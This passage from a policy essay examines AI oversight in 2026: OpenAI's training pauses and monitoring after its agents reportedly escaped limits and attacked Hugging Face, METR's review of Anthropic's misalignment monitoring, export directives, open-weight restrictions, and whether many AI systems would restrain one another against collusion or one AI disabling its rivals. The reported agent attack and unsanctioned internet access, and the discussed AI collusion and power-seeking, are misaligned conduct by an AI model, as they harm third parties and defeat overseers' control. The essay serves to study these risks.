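### Pauses, inspections and lawsuits

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also held back its largest training run and added monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute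 cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that, under the new rules, OpenAI's monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the agents sent more than 500 messages an hour on average, so they could still do considerable harm in an hour. But almost three days passed between the first message and the attack on Hugging Face, so the new rules would probably have prevented the attack if the monitoring had recognised the message board as a problem.

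The reforms didn't prevent the next failure. A research model gained limited internet access about a month later, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company described the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI must also review a new model before staff or customers can use it.

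All this was voluntary. Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down, so pausing put OpenAI at a disadvantage to a competitor that carried on. Competition may make the next pause shorter, or prevent it.

In a risk report in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". The report also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In October, METR published a review of the part on misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly, but that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm.

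METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

In its review, METR thought Anthropic's models were safe mostly because their ability was limited, which is the reason people usually give for the safety of open models. This undermines the usual defense of closed models, that the company controls them. Closed models will also reach the catastrophe threshold first, so the companies have less time to improve their control than users of open models have before those models become dangerous.

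Governments responded more slowly than the companies. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry in the summer and sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

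A supporter of diffusion can fairly conclude from this record that supervision is weak, since outsiders depended on the companies' goodwill and one set of reforms failed within weeks. But the record also includes two pauses, new containment measures, an inquiry and a lawsuit, all of which required an identifiable company that could stop its models or answer in court. Nobody can pause the copies of GLM-5.3 if it turns out to be more dangerous than Z.ai thought.

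Both readings are about harms from which people recovered, and each correction came only after something had gone wrong. The year's events support, at most, the claim that a few developers can learn from small failures when someone discovers them in time.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government strong enough to correct a company can also use the company for its own ends. Anthropic asked for assurances from the Pentagon that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

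Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

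The assurances Anthropic wanted resemble the contract terms that Davidson and colleagues recommend to guard against coups. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that an elected government shouldn't need a private company's permission to decide how to defend the country. But it punished Anthropic instead of just choosing another supplier, which gives other developers a reason not to ask for similar limits. If they stop asking, the government will be able to control the few powerful developers more easily, but they will be less of a check on its power.

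Publishing the model's weights wouldn't have solved this problem, because the Pentagon could then have used the model for surveillance or weapons without asking anyone. Citizens would have had the same model, but not the Pentagon's data, drones or computing power. The remedy for a government that misuses AI is a limit set by a court or legislature, and the appeals court declined to set one in this case.

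### The June directive

The clearest demonstration of control over a closed model came on Friday 12 June, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the models. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It had no quick way to identify foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

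On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). A single letter had made two leading models unavailable worldwide for up to 18 days.

It is unclear whether the danger justified the directive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the directive kept almost nothing from attackers.

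The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules have long covered goods, software and technical information sent abroad. But the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreign customer use software remotely isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access, a step that would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

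Just Security noted at the time that the government hadn't published the order or its reasons. The responsible undersecretary later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Amodei's proposal for blocking dangerous models, published days before the letter, had included outside testing and protection against political favouritism, but the department used a similar power without either safeguard.

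The American government was therefore slower to act when it investigated than when it didn't. This should worry people who want a few controllable developers, because the control that works within hours is the kind most open to abuse. It is also an example of the single point of failure that Microsoft's open letter describes.

Because of the directive, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI company negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a hedge. Restricting access arbitrarily can therefore create demand for models that nobody can control.

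### Keeping the capability with a few

Even well-run supervision fails if the capability leaks, and each additional company with a leading model gives thieves another target. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance a year of having their model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft within five years is then 72%. If better security cuts each company's yearly chance to 1%, the five-year chance falls to 22%. The OpenAI agents that reached the company's research computers are a reason to count AI systems among the possible thieves.

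A thief would probably keep stolen model weights private. This would add another powerful actor that no one supervises, without giving the public the protection that supporters of diffusion want. If the thief later posted the weights online, as the Shadow Brokers did with EternalBlue, small actors would have them too.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by paying for access and training their own models on its answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. This finding supports the restrictions on Chinese AI that the committees were arguing for. They also reported that American firms help supply the training data.

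In October, Anthropic reported copying attempts on an industrial scale. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the company stopped users from editing the history of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning, and kept older models from reaching newer ones. Such measures can slow copying, but a model must answer customers to be useful, and a rival can record the answers. This is a weakness of the compromise in which everyone may use a hosted model and someone can still stop them. The more customers a company serves, the harder it is to tell which of them are copying.

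Chinese developers have their own reasons for publishing their models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) presents the policy as a response to a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders estimate that this shortage leaves China about two years behind the United States, a much longer gap than comparisons of published models suggest. Free models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares giving away the weights and selling services around them to Huawei's sale of cheap telecoms equipment. A country that builds on these models can keep its copies, but it may come to depend on China for updates, cloud computing and chips.

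China's government may not support open release indefinitely. Cheung and Wang expect it to let companies publish basic models freely, review the most advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive within the country. The best open models come from China, so small actors' access to new capabilities depends heavily on which models its officials allow companies to release.

### What a ban on open weights would require

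The United States had no ban on Chinese open-weight models as of early December. In November, officials were considering a much weaker rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use such models, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The House committees also recommend finding out which models organisations are running and building American alternatives.

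A government that wanted to go further could restrict open weights at several points.

| Restriction | Who has to comply | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing by domestic developers | A few companies | Foreign models |
| Hosting and commercial use | Model-sharing sites, cloud companies, other businesses | Private copies and foreign servers |
| Private possession | Anyone with a suitable computer | Whatever searches of private computers miss |
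| Publishing anywhere | Developers in every leading country | Copies people already have |

A ban on domestic developers publishing model weights would be the easiest control to enforce, because few companies can train a leading model and all of them are easy to find. But American law doesn't clearly authorize such a ban. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it that May, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. An export rule for open models would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, as Just Security's analysis of software export bans points out.

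Restrictions on hosting are more promising than they seem. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that criminals would still have to find a banned model on a site such as Hugging Face or run it on rented computers, and that American law can reach both. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that controls can work only at such chokepoints.

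This would work best against the largest models. Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 on the 64 chips its developer recommends will probably have to rent them, and a cloud company could check what its customers run. It would work less well as smaller models gain the same ability. It also would not remove existing copies. If 100,000 people had saved a model and 99.9% of them deleted it, 100 copies would remain, and one person with a foreign server could share it again.

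A blanket ban on Chinese models would also affect users who pose no danger. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that a ban would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model from any country, open or closed, onto the market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Like the tests Amodei wants, these would need China's cooperation.

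Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for leading AI systems, so an agreement to limit publication might need few signatures. China plans to review its most advanced models, which suggests that its government sees some of the same dangers. But such an agreement would let two governments decide who may use the most capable AI, and the June directive gave every other country a reason to fear their decisions.

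## Whether many AI systems would restrain one another

People who trust neither companies nor governments with AI can still hope, as Altman did in 2015, that AI systems will keep one another in check, much as law-abiding people restrain criminals. The comparison depends on four conditions:

- Enough AI systems behave well.
- The systems have different failings, so they don't all go wrong together.
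- Well-behaved systems can detect a harmful one and stop it in time.
- The systems don't collude against people.

Citizens can detect and stop wrongdoers more easily than AI systems can. They can see much of what their neighbours do, and the police are stronger than most criminals. A downloaded model can run on a private computer where no other system can observe it, so nobody may notice it until it attacks. Most well-behaved systems will also be in use for other work, such as writing code or answering email, and someone has to pay for the ones used to guard against attacks. Those systems also have to stop systems that obey dangerous users.

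### Ten systems or ten copies

If each of ten AI systems has a 10% chance of failing dangerously, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion (0.1^10). That chance rises to 10% if the ten are copies of one model and always behave alike.

| | Ten independent systems | Ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 65% | 10% |
| More than half fail | 1 in 6,800 | 10% |
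| All fail | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Independence makes the group much safer if the working systems can stop the failing ones. But if a single failing system could cause a catastrophe before the others reacted, the ten independent systems would be more than six times as dangerous as the ten copies. Variety therefore protects only while no system can cause a catastrophe alone, or while defences can prevent one.

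A small chance of a shared failure also removes most of the benefit. If the ten otherwise independent systems had a 1% chance of sharing a flaw that made them all fail, the chance of total failure would rise from one in ten billion to about 1%.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how independent AI models are by checking whether they give wrong answers to the same questions. If k models have an average correlation of r between their errors, they provide about as much independent information as

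k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

separate models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

All nine AI systems were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected, and their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time instead of 72%. Simulated panels of ten people were worth four to six independent votes. That comparison favors people, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake most people make wouldn't be counted as a mistake.

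Models can make the same errors without influencing one another or having a common origin. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models may both fail on hard questions because the questions are hard. Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed about each question, but this explained only about 7% of the shortfall in accuracy. The cause of shared errors may not matter much for mutual restraint, because an attacker can choose an attack that is hard to recognise, and no guard will stop it if they all miss it.

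Leading models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

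Adding five small open-weight models to six leading closed ones roughly doubled the group's independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent models to 3.8. This is some of the best evidence that open models add useful variety. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than the mixed group (93% versus 92%). The benefit may also shrink as open models improve. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two larger open models, from Mistral and DeepSeek, was also 0.56.

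Forecasting results look even worse but are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Combining different models still helps. In research cited by *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), taking a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In other work it cites, combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. All these tests concern mistakes, not dangerous aims, so they are better evidence about whether AI guards would miss the same attack than about whether they would act together against people.

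### The King's College argument

In April 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues at King's College London and elsewhere gave a mathematical argument for relying on mutual restraint. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, they argue that nobody can perfectly align a sufficiently general AI with human values. They therefore propose "agentic neurodivergence", in which AI systems with deliberately different aims and ways of reasoning compete, cooperate and correct one another.

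The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an AI that runs it internally and whose answers settle if the program stops but keep changing if it doesn't. A method that could always determine whether an AI's behaviour will settle would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such method can exist.

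This rules out a single test that works on every possible AI. It doesn't show that every AI is misaligned, or that nobody can prove a particular one safe. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI, but argue that developers can build systems from parts whose properties they have already proved. Developers could also add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one, but they would need to define exactly what is unacceptable, which is very difficult. That difficulty, rather than the lack of a universal test, may put perfect alignment out of reach in practice.

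The proof also gives no reason to prefer many AI systems to one, because a group of interacting systems can be treated as one large program, and no general method can predict its behaviour either. The researchers' longer preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), acknowledges that steering an AI is "equally impossible" by the same proof. Its mathematical case for variety is that the chance of all systems becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. This repeats the one-in-ten-billion calculation and assumes the independence that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues failed to find in tests of judgement.

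The experiment consisted of debates on ten ethical topics, such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, with 1,029 comments in total. In a group of mostly commercial models, a human expert tried to push the models towards extreme positions. In a group of open models, two of the models tried to do this to the rest. The researchers sorted the comments by meaning and found at most five clusters of opinion in the commercial group and more than twelve in the open one. The open models also changed their opinions more often.

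The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness. The commercial group had one human provocateur and the other group had two AI provocateurs, which probably explains some of the difference, according to the preprint. The commercial group also included Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, and the human swayed Llama more than any other model in that group.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) concludes that the open models formed a more resilient ecosystem, and that commercial models would be harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. But the provocateurs pushed models towards extreme views, and some open models came to accept or tolerate those views. If a good argument can correct a model, a harmful system may also be able to recruit it. The debates didn't test whether well-behaved systems could correct a harmful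 one, and no debater could physically stop another. The experiment is therefore evidence that open models can produce varied opinions, but not that they would prevent a catastrophe.

### Can designers prevent collusion?

AI systems with different failings would still restrain one another poorly if they cooperated against the people relying on them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent this even if they don't trust any individual system. He imagines extremely capable AIs that answer questions. Some propose answers while others look for errors, and a deception works only if every critic goes along with it. If each critic independently had a 30% chance of exposing a deception, ten critics would expose it 97% of the time.

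Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion difficult. They are much easier to create inside one organisation than among strangers running their own models.

| What makes collusion difficult | In a system that one organisation designs | Among open models that strangers run |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | The designer can add critics | Usually present |
| One defector can ruin the plan | Any critic can expose a false answer | Often absent, since a few systems may be enough for an attack |
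| Different histories and aims | The designer can choose different models and reward critics for finding errors | Depends on which models people download |
| Limited communication | The designer decides which systems exchange messages | Agents can communicate over the internet |
| No repeated dealings | Each question can start afresh | Agents can keep records and meet again |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Each system receives only what its task requires | Nobody can enforce this |

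Having many AI systems isn't enough by itself to make them restrain one another. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were similar to one another and could exchange messages, and the attack didn't require every agent to take part.

Drexler's argument supports using several AI systems instead of trusting one, but it only weakly supports publishing weights. The protection depends on someone controlling how the systems interact, and diffusion gives up that control. An organisation could use open models as some of its critics, with the benefit that no provider could withdraw or secretly change them, but models far less dangerous than the best ones could fill this role. Drexler also warns that well-behaved AI wouldn't be enough for safety, because people might build something harmful on purpose, so the world would still need reliable defences.

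### When one system defeats the rest

Mutual restraint also requires more than one powerful system to survive. In a draft paper called "The Polarity Problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when a single AI would permanently disable its rivals and when several would coexist. Their simplest model has two AIs that seek power. The first attacks as soon as it can, while the second starts later and prepares a defence. The first wins if

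attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how many days the second AI is behind the first. If the attack takes 6 days on average, the defence takes 3 and the lag is 60, the first AI almost always wins. If the defence still takes 3 days but the attack takes 30 and the lag is 15, the first AI wins about 0.3% of the time.

The lag that matters is the closest rival's, so publishing weights shortens it only if the published model is closer to the leader than any other rival is. Suppose the best open model is four months behind the leader and its users need a month to prepare a defence. The leader can defeat them with any attack that takes less than five months. If another company has a closed model only one month behind and prepares its defence equally fast, it survives any attack that takes more than two months, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

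Limiting computing power could also help. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days to prepare and a defence takes 50, but the second AI is 51 days behind the first, so the first wins by one day. If both AIs had less computing power and needed 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the defence 75, so the second AI would be ready after 126. This would preserve a balance without giving small actors anything more dangerous, though someone would have to enforce the limit.

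More rivals make domination harder because an attacker has to defeat all of them, and because they differ, one method may not work on everyone. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several such systems. They imagine each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI dominates, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values and can bargain or form alliances on its behalf.

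That reasoning also depends on the systems being independent. If each has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, there is a 35% chance that none of ten independent systems does. With ten copies of one model, the chance is 90%, the same as with a single dominant AI. Even one friendly system in ten may not be enough if any of the others can cause a catastrophe alone.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in wars between AIs. They also concede that encouraging more projects to build powerful AI might not make people safer overall, because dangerous systems would be harder to prevent or to find and disable. Their claim that several systems are preferable to one is therefore much weaker than a recommendation to create as many as possible.

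### Many downloads, few origins

Diffusion puts models in many hands, but most of those models descend from a few originals. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) traced the lineage of 750,495 open models. About one in six was a compressed version of another model, and a small minority of models accounted for a disproportionate share of the descendants.

Alibaba's Qwen family is the most popular starting point for derivative models. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives came from Qwen and 11% from Llama, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Two of that month's new derivatives, picked at random, had a nearly 50% chance of both coming from Qwen. By August, Hugging Face had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Qwen includes more than 460 models, according to Fortune (2026), so two Qwen derivatives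 may have different parents.

Retraining copies of a model makes them only partly independent of one another. Hossain and colleagues compared two models they had trained from the same Qwen original with different random settings. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second model added only 0.11 of an independent vote to a panel. Copies that users retrain on different material for different purposes may vary more.

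Changing what a model is willing to do may not remove its blind spots, so a trick that fools one derivative of a model might fool thousands of others, even if they serve rival owners and have little reason to collude.

Mutual restraint therefore depends more on how many developers train models separately than on how many people download them. A new model trained on different material could add more protection than another million copies of Qwen. But the results for GPT, Claude and Grok suggest that even rival companies produce models with many of the same faults. Variety may shrink further if developers train their models on competitors' answers, as the House committees accused Chinese companies of doing, because those models may also pick up the competitors' mistakes.
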